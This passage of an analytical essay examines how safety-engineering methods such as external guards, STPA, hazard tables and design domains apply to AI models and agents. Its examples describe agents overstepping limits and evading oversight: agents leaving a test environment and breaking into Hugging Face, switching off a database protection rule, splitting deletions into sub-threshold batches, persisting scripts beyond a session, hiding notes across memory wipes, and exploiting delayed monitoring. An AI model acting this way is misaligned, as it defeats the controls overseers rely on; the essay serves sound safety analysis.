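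Making an agent act unsafely a tenth as often improves the result exactly as much as using a guard that misses a tenth as many unsafe actions, so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby describe some work inside the model, such as reducing hallucinations, as "welcome and necessary", which is milder than their closing call to stop trying to align models. Their preference for guards has to rest on engineers having better evidence about the guard than about the model. Engineers clearly do have better evidence when the guard is a short program that compares a distance with a limit. When the guard is another language model, its makers understand it no better than they understand the agent. It may still be worth having, since its task is narrower and easier to test, but the argument for relying on it is much weaker.

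### Where the approach strains

A guard needs a rule, and nobody can write one for many of the tasks people give to agents. Suppose a company asks an agent to settle a customer's complaint. A guard can check that the refund is below a limit and that the reply contains no card numbers. It cannot easily check whether the reply is fair or promises something the company does not do. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the phrase "I know it when I see it" to describe this kind of correctness.

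A vague rule also produces false alarms. If the guard in the invented example wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, it will block about 10,000 safe actions out of every million, along with fewer than 1,000 unsafe ones. About ten out of every eleven alarms would be false, and the staff who review them might soon approve most of the blocked actions without much thought.

Even people who read carefully can share the model's mistakes. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that reviewers who read fluent, coherent output from a tool may think they understand the system, and find out how little they understand only when they have to explain it step by step. He is writing about the documents that engineers use to justify a system, but the point applies equally to a person who approves an agent's plan after reading the agent's own explanation of it, so that person is not an independent layer of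 protection.

An AI system can cause harm without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a capable model can help somebody make a biological weapon, sway an election through social networks or find weaknesses in computer systems. An agent that finds a security flaw has worked correctly whether the person asking wants to repair the flaw or exploit it, so a guard would have to assess the person's intent, not just look for errors. A guard that checks social network posts one at a time could also miss a campaign to sway an election, because each post may be unobjectionable on its own.

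The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a similar limit. It supports defence in depth for general-purpose AI, comparing it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against infection because none is fully effective alone. But it says such methods are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because they deal with accidents and misuse better than with systemic risks, which come from wide use of AI across society. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly think AI may become so embedded in social life that the boundary of the system is wider than its designers expected. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which arise from a system's complexity and the close links between its parts, both of which increase with extra layers of defence.

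All these difficulties arise even if the agent never tries to get round its guard, as some agents have done.

Whoever builds the outer system also needs to know how the model inside it tends to fail, which Snover calls the hardest step at present. Hard disk makers supply error rates and an expected time between failures, but for AI models engineers have "categories of concern, not engineering inputs". He also admits that engineers have no dependable way to tell when a model is about to hallucinate, and little experience of how an AI system should fall back safely.

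Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in a fictional example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people, wants to use an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The example suits Bloomfield and Rushby's approach in one respect, because engineers can review and test the code before it goes into a robot. But RobotCorp would also benefit from a "component safety case" from the model's developer, an argument with evidence about the model itself that the company could build on. For the risk they studied, Barrett and colleagues could draw on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published and that a team led by one of them had reviewed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They report that frontier developers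 do not otherwise supply such cases to customers.

RobotCorp needs to know what the model does wrong, how often and under what conditions, much as the buyer of a sensor does. This doesn't contradict Snover's claim that components can't be safe or unsafe, because RobotCorp doesn't need a verdict that the model is safe. In October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby similarly urged developers to share their assurance evidence with application builders and give them a way to add external checks. As long as developers withhold that evidence, builders have to guess which faults to guard against.

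Barrett and colleagues also consider a company, RobotCorp, that detects a problem late. It can switch the agent off, but the code the agent has already written stays in the robots that customers have bought.

### Whether artificial general intelligence is remote

Bloomfield and Rushby's four kinds of system do not include artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, or the superintelligence that might follow. They accept that such systems would bring "existential" harms, such as a takeover of society, but they want policymakers to concentrate on what they call AFGI, systems a little more powerful than those of 2025, acting together with people. The "FG" stands for "fairly good" or "fairly general". They describe the attention policymakers give to long-term existential risks as a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture, in which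 a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

They argue that the threat is remote because AGI needs "real intelligence" and current technology is a long way from providing it. Their two-page paper offers no measurement to support this. They add that people owe their power more to cooperation, society and culture than to intelligence, so a very intelligent machine would not automatically be powerful.

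AI agents have become much more capable in the year since. Bloomfield and Rushby had warned about harm from AI acting together with people, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they cooperated with one another rather than with people. If cooperation is what makes people powerful, then agents' ability to cooperate is a reason for concern, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider it.

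The break-in does not show that AGI is near. Hacking is only one skill, and better partitioning might have contained the agents. Khlaaf believes ordinary security engineering would have contained them. But the claim that AGI is a long way off, which was a judgement about the technology of 2025, is harder to defend in October 2026.

Much of Bloomfield and Rushby's argument holds however capable the model is. They distrust models because nobody understands how models work, and greater capability does not make a model easier to understand. The advice to put checks outside the model is therefore at least as good for a stronger model as for a weaker one.

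They do need the premise to claim that outside checks can be good enough. An outside check works when checking is easier than doing. For example, it is easier to see that a car is too close to an obstacle than to drive the car. This stays true of some hard tasks however capable the system is. A short program can check each step of a formal mathematical proof. Most of the work people would want from an AGI, such as running a company, is not like that. If neither people nor any trusted tool can follow a system's plans, its guard has no good basis for approving them.

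Their advice on priorities depends on the premise even more. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a small chance of losing everything can outweigh a large chance of a lesser harm, since they write that existential threats call for massive assurance even when the probability is low. They also write that the response to such a threat would have to come from outside the system, such as "coordinated destructive resistance", which presumably means people uniting to destroy the machines. That comes close to admitting that guards would not hold an AGI. Since they also consider the alignment of opaque models intractable, someone who expects AGI within ten years could accept every engineering point in their paper and conclude that nobody should build AGI.

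Bloomfield and Rushby have published several papers since, including a joint report in December 2025 on how to quantify confidence in an assurance argument. Bloomfield's April 2026 paper is more relevant to the premise. He draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt for the idea that people faced with something unprecedented first try to force it into old frameworks, and he writes that "disasters occur when the unprecedented is dismissed as impossible". He is writing about rapid change in technology and institutions generally, but the warning applies quite well to the way he and Rushby set AGI aside six months earlier.

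The August 2026 paper with Barrett, which Rushby did not co-author, does address the most extreme version of the threat. Besides RobotCorp, it examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Barrett and colleagues' method requires decision-makers to show that they understand what they are deciding. The paper uses the book's argument as a stress test for this method because the argument is highly uncertain and the stakes are high. Barrett and colleagues found that the method could still be useful. When engineers have no system to measure, they can ask how well facts support the argument's theoretical steps. People may turn out to be unable to understand very advanced AI, which Barrett and colleagues say would itself be useful to know. They also list loss of control over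 AI among the reasons why decision-makers need to understand frontier systems better.

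## The reply that general-purpose models lack the specification the methods need

Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to check a model from outside assumes that somebody knows what the whole system is for. Critics reply that nobody knows this about a general-purpose model or can predict how it will behave. They argue that hazard analysis, testing and certification all start from a specification, a written statement of what a product must do and under what conditions, and that a general-purpose model has none.

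### Following a requirement through to the product

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report from the US National Academies, describes a sequence in which engineers write the safety requirements only after the hazard analysis, then design the product and check that it meets them. Engineers often draw the steps after the hazard analysis as a V, with requirements and increasingly detailed designs down the left side, the finished product at the bottom and the tests up the right side. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner explain that the car industry's version ties each type of test to a design or requirement document.

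Suppose a hospital wants conventional software to write discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. One requirement is that the letter must list every drug the ward stopped. A designer gives this job to a part of the program that compares the drug chart at admission with the chart at discharge. A programmer writes that part, and a tester runs it on records of patients whose drugs changed. If a letter later leaves out a drug, engineers can follow the requirement down to the code that failed, an ability they call traceability.

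Suppose the hospital uses a language model instead. Its developer trained it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text and then trained it further on particular tasks. No part of the model corresponds to the requirement about stopped drugs. If the model leaves a stopped drug out of a letter, the developer can add examples of correct letters, train it again and measure whether it makes the mistake less often. But nobody can identify the part of the model that now enforces the requirement, or be sure that the new training did not change its other behaviour. This illustrates Khlaaf's remark that a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns.

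The problems described so far would also arise for a model that only wrote discharge letters, but a general-purpose model also lacks a fixed use. The autopilot's engineers knew that their software would fly an aeroplane, so they could ask what would happen if the nose pitched down. People use the same language model to draft letters, write programs and answer customers' complaints, and each use has its own hazards.

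The developer does not have a full list of the model's abilities. The model is trained to predict the next word, and that goal does not specify skill in chemistry or programming, so the developer has to test for such abilities after training. Much of what frontier developers promise in their safety protocols is this kind of testing. A test can show that an ability is present, but a poor result may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. If nobody has looked for an ability, the hazards that depend on it will be left out of any list of hazards.

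### How much of this safety engineers accept

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars since the mid-1990s and helped bring about a safety standard for them. In a LinkedIn post, he wrote that machine learning "breaks current approaches to safety engineering" because these approaches depend on traceability from requirements through implementation to validation, the final check that a product suits its purpose. He was commenting on a story that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The air force denied having run the simulation.

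Koopman argues that engineers test a product to confirm that a careful process produced what they expected, not to make the product safe, so a failed test is a sign that something went wrong earlier. A trained model has no such process behind it, and testing only shows the developer how the training turned out. He adds that good engineers object when a requirement is ambiguous or likely to have bad results. Training a model provides no such check.

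Koopman recognized this difficulty long before chatbots. The slides for his paper with Wagner list the problems with applying the V model to a fully self-driving car. The requirements and high-level design are implicit in the training data, so engineers have no document to test against. Some algorithms are also non-deterministic, so repeating a test may give a different result.

Khlaaf concedes, for a similar reason, that formal verification does not work for trained models. Formal verification and static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, both deal with code that somebody wrote. In a trained model, that code mostly does arithmetic on millions or billions of numbers set by training, and the model's behaviour depends on those numbers. Engineers could prove that the arithmetic is correct and still not know whether the model will leave a drug out of a letter. Khlaaf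 still wants them to analyse the code, because ordinary bugs can affect a model's behaviour. In one case she cites, a "not a number" error in a calculation caused uncontrolled acceleration. She also thinks formal methods will have to cover the history of the training data.

The National Academies committee similarly found that existing ways of validating software are not generally compatible with machine learning that does not start from a specification. A learned component's training examples are, in effect, its specification, which the committee says "will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers have to assume that when an input lies between two examples, the component's output will lie between the two correct answers.

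A system can also learn the wrong thing from correct examples. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as important evidence for a bear. The pictures fitted both "recognise a bear" and "recognise snow", and the data contained nothing to indicate which the designers intended.

The committee compares the two fields by their error rates. The best image classifier it cites is wrong 3% of the time on a standard test, whereas a common expectation for a safety-critical system is one error in a billion, a rate about 30 million times lower. The comparison is rough, since most mislabelled photographs would not cause an accident, and the committee expects engineers to make up the difference with other sensors and safeguards. It thinks statistical learning alone cannot do so.

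Its remedy keeps the V but changes what goes into it. Engineers divide the system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in the rain. For each scenario, they set an accuracy target and work out how much training data they need and how varied it has to be. A separate team collects its own data and measures the errors in each scenario, so that good results in common situations cannot hide bad ones in rare situations. The training data then partly replaces the written specification.

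For the machines the committee studied, this supports the moderate claim that the principles suffice but some techniques need extending. Those machines were cars, medical robots, power grids and similar physical systems as they stood at the end of 2024, and the committee did not concentrate on chatbots. It is much less encouraging about foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and adapted by developers to many tasks. It says that their scale has so far made it virtually impossible to explain their outputs or trace them to a cause, and that their performance falls short of safety standards. The catalogue would not help much either, because engineers can list scenarios only for a system whose operating conditions they know, and a foundation model's range of conditions is only whatever its training data covered.

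The concession is common in the field. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a seminar that Koopman helped to organise, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues call it "widely accepted" that AI disrupts safety engineering's methods and practices. Anyone who defends the strong claim that the methods suffice as they stand must therefore disagree with many of the people who use them.

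### Standards for what a model can do

Some critics conclude that safety standards should no longer depend on use. In *We have no science of safe AI*, a report for the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, Janků, Reddel and colleagues note that most industries have their own standards for what is safe enough, and that people rightly expect more safety in medical diagnosis than in correcting spelling. This suits medicines and aircraft because each belongs to one setting, but a single AI model could design an aircraft or test a drug, depending on what somebody asks of it. Janků and colleagues compare the model to a pencil that could turn into a gun at any time, and that no theatre would therefore let a visitor bring in.

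They propose to set the standard by what a model can do. They say a drone built to take family photographs should get the same scrutiny as a military drone if it can also carry heavy loads. Likewise, a powerful model should meet a very high standard even if its developer uses it only for harmless purposes or never releases it.

Setting the safety standard by what a model can do gives the developer a duty before anyone has chosen a use for it, which assessing each use does not. There is a precedent in safety practice, since governments regulate explosives by what the material can do, whatever the buyer says it is for. But a stricter standard does not provide a way to show that a model meets it. The proposal also depends on knowing what the model can do, and finding every ability of a language model is harder than weighing a drone's load. If testers miss a dangerous ability, the developer will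 apply too low a standard.

Janků and colleagues also overstate the contrast with other industries. They say that risk assessment elsewhere is typically a one-time evaluation, but system safety work continues for as long as a product is in service. They accept that the traditional methods are useful starting points, so they are defending the weak claim that the methods are necessary but not sufficient. Their best point, which is narrower than their report's title, is that the developer of a model with no settled use has nothing to comply with in a standard written for a particular use.

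### One application at a time

Khlaaf argues that developers and auditors should assess a general-purpose model separately for each intended use, rather than try to assess it for every use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design of aircraft against specific airworthiness requirements. No regulator has a procedure for approving "vehicles" in general, yet airliners have become very safe. She thinks that insisting on solving the general problem first would be unproductive and go against established practice.

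She proposes describing each use with an operational design domain, a statement of operating conditions that makers of self-driving cars already write. Theirs covers conditions such as roads and weather, so she drew up a version for AI with five categories. Assessors go through the subcategories of each and ask what hazards could arise when they interact. She was partly responding to a weakness in earlier work, including a hazard analysis framework for code-writing models that she and colleagues published in 2022. A year later, she judged its list of hazard sources too general to support a systematic search.

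The table applies the categories to an invented product, software that uses a general-purpose language model to draft discharge letters in one hospital.

| Category | What it covers | In the discharge-letter product |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the particular use | Human health: drafts, in English, for adults leaving the general medical wards |
| Users and agents | The people who build, run, supervise or feel the effects of the system | The doctor who signs, the family doctor who acts on the letter, the patient, the software company, the model's developer |
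| Vector | The route by which a hazard enters or spreads | Ward notes and drug charts, the model, the editing screen, later updates |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Older patients who take many drugs, patients who needed an interpreter, pregnant patients |
| Assets | Data, equipment, staff, money and others | Confidential records and the accuracy of the patient's file |

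One hazard is that a draft leaves out the ward's decision to stop a blood-thinning drug. The trigger might be a doctor recording the decision only in a handwritten-style note on the last day, and not in the drug chart. The family doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient could bleed to death. In the scheme Khlaaf uses, severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The assessors might rate this hazard 1C, catastrophic and occasional.

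They then look for a way to reduce the risk. A short conventional program could compare the drugs in the draft with the chart, but it would miss a decision that appears only in the notes. So the hospital might also refuse to produce a draft until a doctor has updated the chart. If the assessors think omissions are now remote, they change the rating to 1D, decide whether that is acceptable and, if not, start again. The choice between C and D is the uncertain part, because nobody has failure records for such a model like those for a valve. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to future research.

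The categories are useful because they raise questions that the designers might not think of. A team worried about drugs has little reason to think about language, but language is one of the protected characteristics, and a patient who spoke through an interpreter may have shorter notes and so a less accurate letter. Khlaaf's sample entry, which has the same form, describes a skin cancer classifier that could miss cancers on skin that is not white because its training data did not properly represent some groups of people. She rates this hazard 2B, critical and probable.

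Her category for people covers each person's role. A doctor who reads the draft to correct it needs time and the patient's notes, while a doctor whose role is to be accountable for the letter needs only to sign it. In Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, a podcast interview about his book on the safety of AI in physical machines, Koopman says people find it very hard to stay alert once a system has been right a thousand times in a row. He uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose real function is to take the blame when the machine makes a mistake. An analyst who accepted this would treat a tired doctor's signature as a weak safeguard.

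The exercise also shows that part of the missing specification matters less than the critics suggest. The assessors didn't need to know why the model leaves things out. They could assume that a draft might contain any error, then ask who would act on it and what would stop them. Engineers have long analysed systems that include people, and nobody has a specification of the junior doctor who might otherwise write the letter. Hospitals do know a good deal about the mistakes junior doctors make, and different doctors tend to make different ones, whereas a fault in one widely used model could appear in hundreds of hospitals on the same day. This makes the worst case more severe, but the analysis is still possible. The lack of traceability becomes a problem later, when somebody has to show that the remaining errors are rare enough.

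### Keeping the product inside its domain

A design domain helps only while the product is used within it. The National Academies committee says that an image-reading system trained at a university hospital often makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as a veterans' hospital. The discharge-letter product could have the same problem at a children's hospital, so the company would have to repeat the assessment if it sold the product there.

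Ideally, engineers would build a detector that recognises when a system has left its domain and stops it from operating. A car designed for motorways in daylight can use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check for fog. The committee points out that if the detector itself uses machine learning, it will also make mistakes. To train one, engineers have to "surround" the domain with examples of conditions outside it. They also need a detector for novelty, meaning things inside the domain that the training did not cover, such as a new kind of vehicle. This leads to a paradox, because once engineers have collected examples of something new, they will usually want to train the system on them, and then it is no longer new. The committee concludes that engineers cannot check before deployment whether their examples represent what the system will meet.

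Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, proposes a machine-learning researcher's version of the same programme. He too starts by defining the operational design domain, and he adds detection of anomalies and departures from that domain. But he treats design as never finished, because the system has to keep adapting. This weakens the comparison with aviation, since a certificate for a particular design gives less assurance about a product that its makers keep changing.

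### Models released for any use

The proposal fits the discharge-letter product because a company chose a use and can be held to it. A chatbot open to the public has no such use. Its developer could in principle assess every application, but the work would be enormous. For a single application, the main headings in Khlaaf's list give 8 kinds of people, 6 kinds of vector, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, or

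8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations

Most of these would be empty, and a competent team would handle many of them together. Khlaaf also lists 17 fields of application, which raises the number to 108,528, and a field such as human health contains many separate uses.

The developer could instead declare a narrow domain, for example by telling users not to rely on the chatbot for medical purposes. That would do little to stop a doctor from pasting in notes and asking for a shorter version. A detector would have to recognise this as medical work, and the examples "surrounding" the domain would have to include nearly everything else people might type. Koopman (2025) says in his slides that a safety case has to address who handles a departure from the stated environment and who prevents deliberate abuse. For a public chatbot, most of that responsibility falls on the users. In the Embedded interview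 he advises people who want to use a chatbot to ask what their own hazard and risk analysis is. This is good advice for an engineer, but he also says less sophisticated users may believe a chatbot because it sounds confident. Those users are the least likely to do such an analysis.

Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, have even less control over how it is used. Anyone can download the weights, remove any restrictions and use the model for something else.

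Agents are hard to specify even when the use is fixed. Suppose the hospital asks an agent to arrange a patient's whole discharge. It reads the notes, writes the letter, messages the pharmacy and books transport. When the booking page fails, it writes a small program to work around the fault. The application and the people are the same as before, but the analyst can no longer fill in the vector category, because the agent chooses its routes while it works.

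The hospital can make the analysis possible again by allowing the agent only to read records and save drafts, which reduces it to the letter-drafting software. An analyst can examine the hazards of each narrow permission added after that, but permission to run any program or visit any website brings an unlimited number of hazards. Such broad permissions are much of the reason people buy agents.

OpenAI's test of its hacking agents in July 2026 had a stated purpose and environment, but the agents left that environment. A defender of Khlaaf's proposal could answer that the test was an application, and that a proper assessment would have covered what could happen if the agents got out. That is a fair answer about finding the hazard, but specifying the boundaries of a domain does not keep an agent inside them.

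### What a refusal to certify achieves

Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, which implies that engineers who cannot assess a general-purpose model can decline to certify it. This can work in a hospital or an airline, where the buyer or the regulator can reject the model and keep the older system, so the model harms nobody. The refusal also puts pressure on the seller to offer a narrower product that somebody can assess.

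Refusing to certify a product works when somebody has the authority to keep it out of service. An airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate, but developers release general-purpose models to the public without any comparable approval. If a safety engineer declines to certify a chatbot that millions of people already use, those people still face the same hazards. The engineer is right that nobody knows how to show that the chatbot is safe, and AI researchers agree. A government could make the refusal effective by banning such models until somebody can assess them, but that is a political decision, and few of the engineers who make this argument state that step explicitly.

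Practice has not moved steadily towards an answer either. In a 2016 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Koopman thought it "within reach" to structure a self-driving system so that existing software safety methods would apply, even though certifying its learning algorithms would stay hard. James (2026), reporting on a June 2026 conference, quotes him as saying that "everyone is struggling" with how to design and evaluate safe AI in physical machines. Robotaxis were carrying passengers by then, and their uses are far easier to state than a chatbot's.

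Aviation offers a partial precedent for dividing safety work between a component's developer and the maker of the larger system. Regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, and an aircraft maker can rely on the engine's stated thrust and temperature limits. A component safety case for an AI model could give similar assurances to companies that build systems with it. But an engine's certificate is useful because its limits are known and the engine stays within them. To offer the equivalent, a model's developer would have to write much of the specification that general-purpose models are said to lack.

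## What happened when hazard analysis was tried on AI systems

Engineers can list the ways a system might cause harm even without a full specification, and several teams have tried this on AI systems. They first had to choose a method, and safety engineers disagree about which existing methods suit modern software.

### Why the older tools fell out of favour

Leveson objects that the older tools mostly cover things that break. This is true of fault trees and of bow-tie diagrams, which put the accident in the middle with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks, for example, what would follow if a pipe carried too much or nothing at all. Leveson calls HAZOP very powerful because it covers deviations as well as failures, but she thinks it still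 overlooks many accidents in which every part does its job.

Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene did react and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This trapped the gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. The reactor exploded even though the safety devices had all worked as designed.

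A company that replaces an AI model with a new version but keeps relying on tests of the old one is in a similar position to Shell with its changed pellets.

FMEA, which goes through a system component by component, has particular trouble with AI. An analyst can enter a language model as one component and "gives a wrong answer" as its failure mode, but then almost every harm ends up in the same row. That row also leaves out cases where the model does exactly what someone asked but the request was bad. Mylius reports that Khlaaf, who complains that AI researchers misapply FMEA, has proposed using STPA to analyse behaviour that emerges when subsystems interact. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues considered fault trees, bow ties, HAZOP and FMEA for AI agents and set all four aside. They argue that HAZOP needs sections with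 a clear design intent, and that fault trees and bow ties need a triggering event, which may not exist when people lose control of a system gradually.

STPA became the usual candidate because it starts from control rather than failures. Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines must keep a system within limits and accidents happen when they don't. A controller can be a manager, a team, a program or an AI model, so one diagram can include them all. The aviation, defence and car industries already use STPA widely, which supports the view that existing methods can cope with AI. But it is still young, as Leveson and John Thomas published its handbook only in 2018.

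### The four steps, applied to a coding agent

Suppose an online furniture store lets an AI coding agent change the live database that holds its customers and orders. An engineer asks the agent to remove duplicate customer records.

The analyst starts with losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Here, customers might lose orders they have paid for, the shop might have to stop trading, or private data might leak. The analyst then identifies hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the database having missing or wrong records that the company cannot restore. Each hazard is then restated as a constraint that rules it out, in this case that the company must always be able to restore the database. None of these steps requires knowing how a language model behaves.

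The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The head of engineering decides what the agent may do. The engineer gives it tasks, approves its riskier commands and can stop it. The agent sends commands to the database. In return, the database reports how many records each command changed, and the agent reports to the engineer what it has done. Each controller has a picture of the current state of whatever it controls, which Leveson calls a process model. The operators at Moerdijk had a wrong process model, because they took the alarms and pressure swings for a normal part of starting the reactor.

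Describing the agent's process model, meaning its internal picture of the system it controls, is the first step where the analyst has to guess how the agent will behave. The process model of a conventional program may be a few variables, such as a pressure reading, which an engineer can inspect. Nobody can look up whether the agent is treating a database as live or as a test copy. The analyst also has to guess which arrows to draw in the control diagram. An agent that can run programs could write a script that deletes records every night after its session has ended, and the diagram will show that route only if the analyst thinks of it.

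In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. STPA lists four ways an action can be unsafe: the controller may fail to take it, take it when it causes a hazard, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table shows this analysis for two actions.

| Control action | Not taken | Taken, and causes a hazard | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
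|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes duplicate records | Duplicates remain and customers receive orders twice | Agent deletes records that are not duplicates | Agent deletes records before the backup has finished | Agent stops halfway, leaving orders that belong to no customer |
| Engineer stops the agent | Agent goes on deleting the wrong records | Engineer interrupts a sound change and leaves it half done | Engineer stops the agent after the records have gone | Engineer lets the agent resume before anyone has checked the damage |

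The analyst needs to guess much less at this step because STPA is a worst-case method. The analyst asks whether it would be dangerous for the agent to delete the wrong records, regardless of how often it would do so. The lack of a specification therefore matters much less.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The agent might mistake a father and son with the same name and address for duplicates and delete one of their records. It might connect to the live database after mistaking it for the test copy. The database might report 4,000 deletions when the engineer expected 40, and the engineer might not read the report. Any of these scenarios could also apply to a human contractor.

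Other scenarios depend much more on the model. Suppose the database refuses a deletion because a rule protects the records of customers with unpaid bills. The agent might stop and ask the engineer, or it might switch the rule off and carry on. The analyst could read a conventional program's code to find out what it would do, but has to run trials of the agent. Even if the agent stops to ask in a hundred trials, it may still switch the rule off the next time. Predicting what it will do is the biggest guess in the analysis. A cautious analyst can avoid that guess by keeping every scenario that anyone can imagine, but this makes the list longer.

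The analyst then turns the scenarios into safety requirements, some of which hold whatever the model does. For example, if the agent's account can write only to a copy of the database, the agent can't use that account to delete a live record. Other requirements, such as having the engineer read the agent's explanation before approving a deletion, depend on guesses about the model.

Each new control also needs its own analysis. If the company required a second person to approve any deletion of 100 records or more, the agent could still delete 4,950 records in fifty batches of 99. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported its internal coding agents splitting up payloads to get round restrictions.

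### Trials on systems with a settled use

Rismani and colleagues (2024) tried STPA on three systems that use machine learning. The first, in the Netherlands, uses a simple statistical model to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second, in Canada, learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each diabetic patient. The third is a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author followed the steps in the STPA handbook, consulted developers and researchers, and for the image generators also interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with fifteen. For each system, the team diagrammed three parts of its development and use.

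The most useful findings were about the people around the models. The sepsis program is meant to warn of sepsis before a doctor suspects it. But the team preparing its data could choose clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. The program would then presumably do well in tests but be of little use on the ward. The diagram also made the team ask whether doctors were free to ignore the warning. If a hospital requires them to act on it, the program controls the doctor. In the storyboard case, product managers passed safety requirements down to the data scientists but got no feedback on whether the training data met them.

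Rismani and colleagues concluded that the steps apply readily to AI with a few adaptations. The largest was expanding the list of losses to include, for example, loss of creativity and diversity. They also met the limit that Khlaaf describes. Because developers do not control what a model learns, the team found it hard to draw a boundary around the model itself. *RL-STPA* (2026) deals with systems that learn by trial and error, as the insulin program does. It makes the stronger claim that STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained neural networks.

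Rismani and colleagues checked their results against the research literature and with experts. These checks can show that the hazards are plausible, but not that people without STPA would have missed them. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the resulting guide. None of the systems was an agent, although the team expects the diagrams to help show where people lack control over an agent.

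Drawing the diagram takes local knowledge that a safety engineer may not have. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) had participants map the system around algorithmic tools, then used the maps in a full STPA. Participants did only the mapping because the whole method was considered too complex.

### Trials on agents inside an AI company

In Mylius's 2025 study, an AI agent helps researchers at an AI company by running experiments, editing code and using the web. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for a similar system, arguing that its safeguards would keep the agent from sending company secrets to outsiders even if it tried. Mylius wanted to know what STPA could add.

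He listed six losses and worked from a set of eighteen hazards, then followed one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard that could cause it, the agent sending sensitive data out of the company. His numbering of the control actions goes up to at least 24, and each can be unsafe in four ways, which makes at least 96 cells to fill in. He followed four unsafe actions through to loss scenarios as illustrations. In one scenario, the security team notices an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down because of pressure to finish important research. In another, a bug stops the software from wiping the agent's memory between tasks, and nothing checks that the wipe worked. The agent could also keep notes across wipes by making small changes to files it is allowed to edit, or persuade the person who audits its work that a suspicious result is fine.

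Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that an unstructured search may miss, and that dealing with them would strengthen the safety case. The scenarios are good, and the delayed shutdown is the kind of organisational cause that Leveson says the older tools leave out. But the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so anyone looking for gaps could expect to find some. Mylius also says that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He took the list of hazards as given, so the trial did not test whether STPA could have found them. The trial also left out everything the company does before it deploys the agent.

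He recommended that AI companies try the method on real systems, starting with one or two people and one threat. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months applying STPA to the reliability of an ordinary service. They found defects, and fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The small amount of staff time is encouraging, but the estimate of prevented incidents was made in hindsight, and one of the two people who reported it was Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook.

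Carlucci and colleagues returned to this setting in June 2026, with an agent that writes code for the company that developed it. Without access to a company, they constructed a typical one from published safety policies, reports on particular models, and laws. They assumed it already had safeguards such as monitoring and human review of code. Using STPA, they singled out a shutdown command that comes too late. This can happen even if nothing breaks, because staff may be waiting for permission or the warning may be in a queue. OpenAI reports that its monitors review the actions of its internal coding agents after a delay of about 30 minutes. An agent that acted once every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

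Carlucci and colleagues used two related methods alongside STPA. The first, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, looks for gaps in a plan of who is responsible for what. They applied it to the published documents and found about 50 points, including four important control actions, such as pausing or restricting an agent, that the documents assign to nobody in particular. The documents name somebody who can approve wider use of a model before a full audit but nobody who can narrow its use. The companies may have such people without saying so.

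The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a disaster when every control works as designed. The team used it to describe how safeguards might gradually weaken. A reviewer who receives the agent's code together with its explanation tends to check the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently. As the agent writes more of the company's code, including the tests, any bias it has also enters the tests meant to catch that bias. The team rejected two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic, so the exercise did not simply confirm every suggestion.

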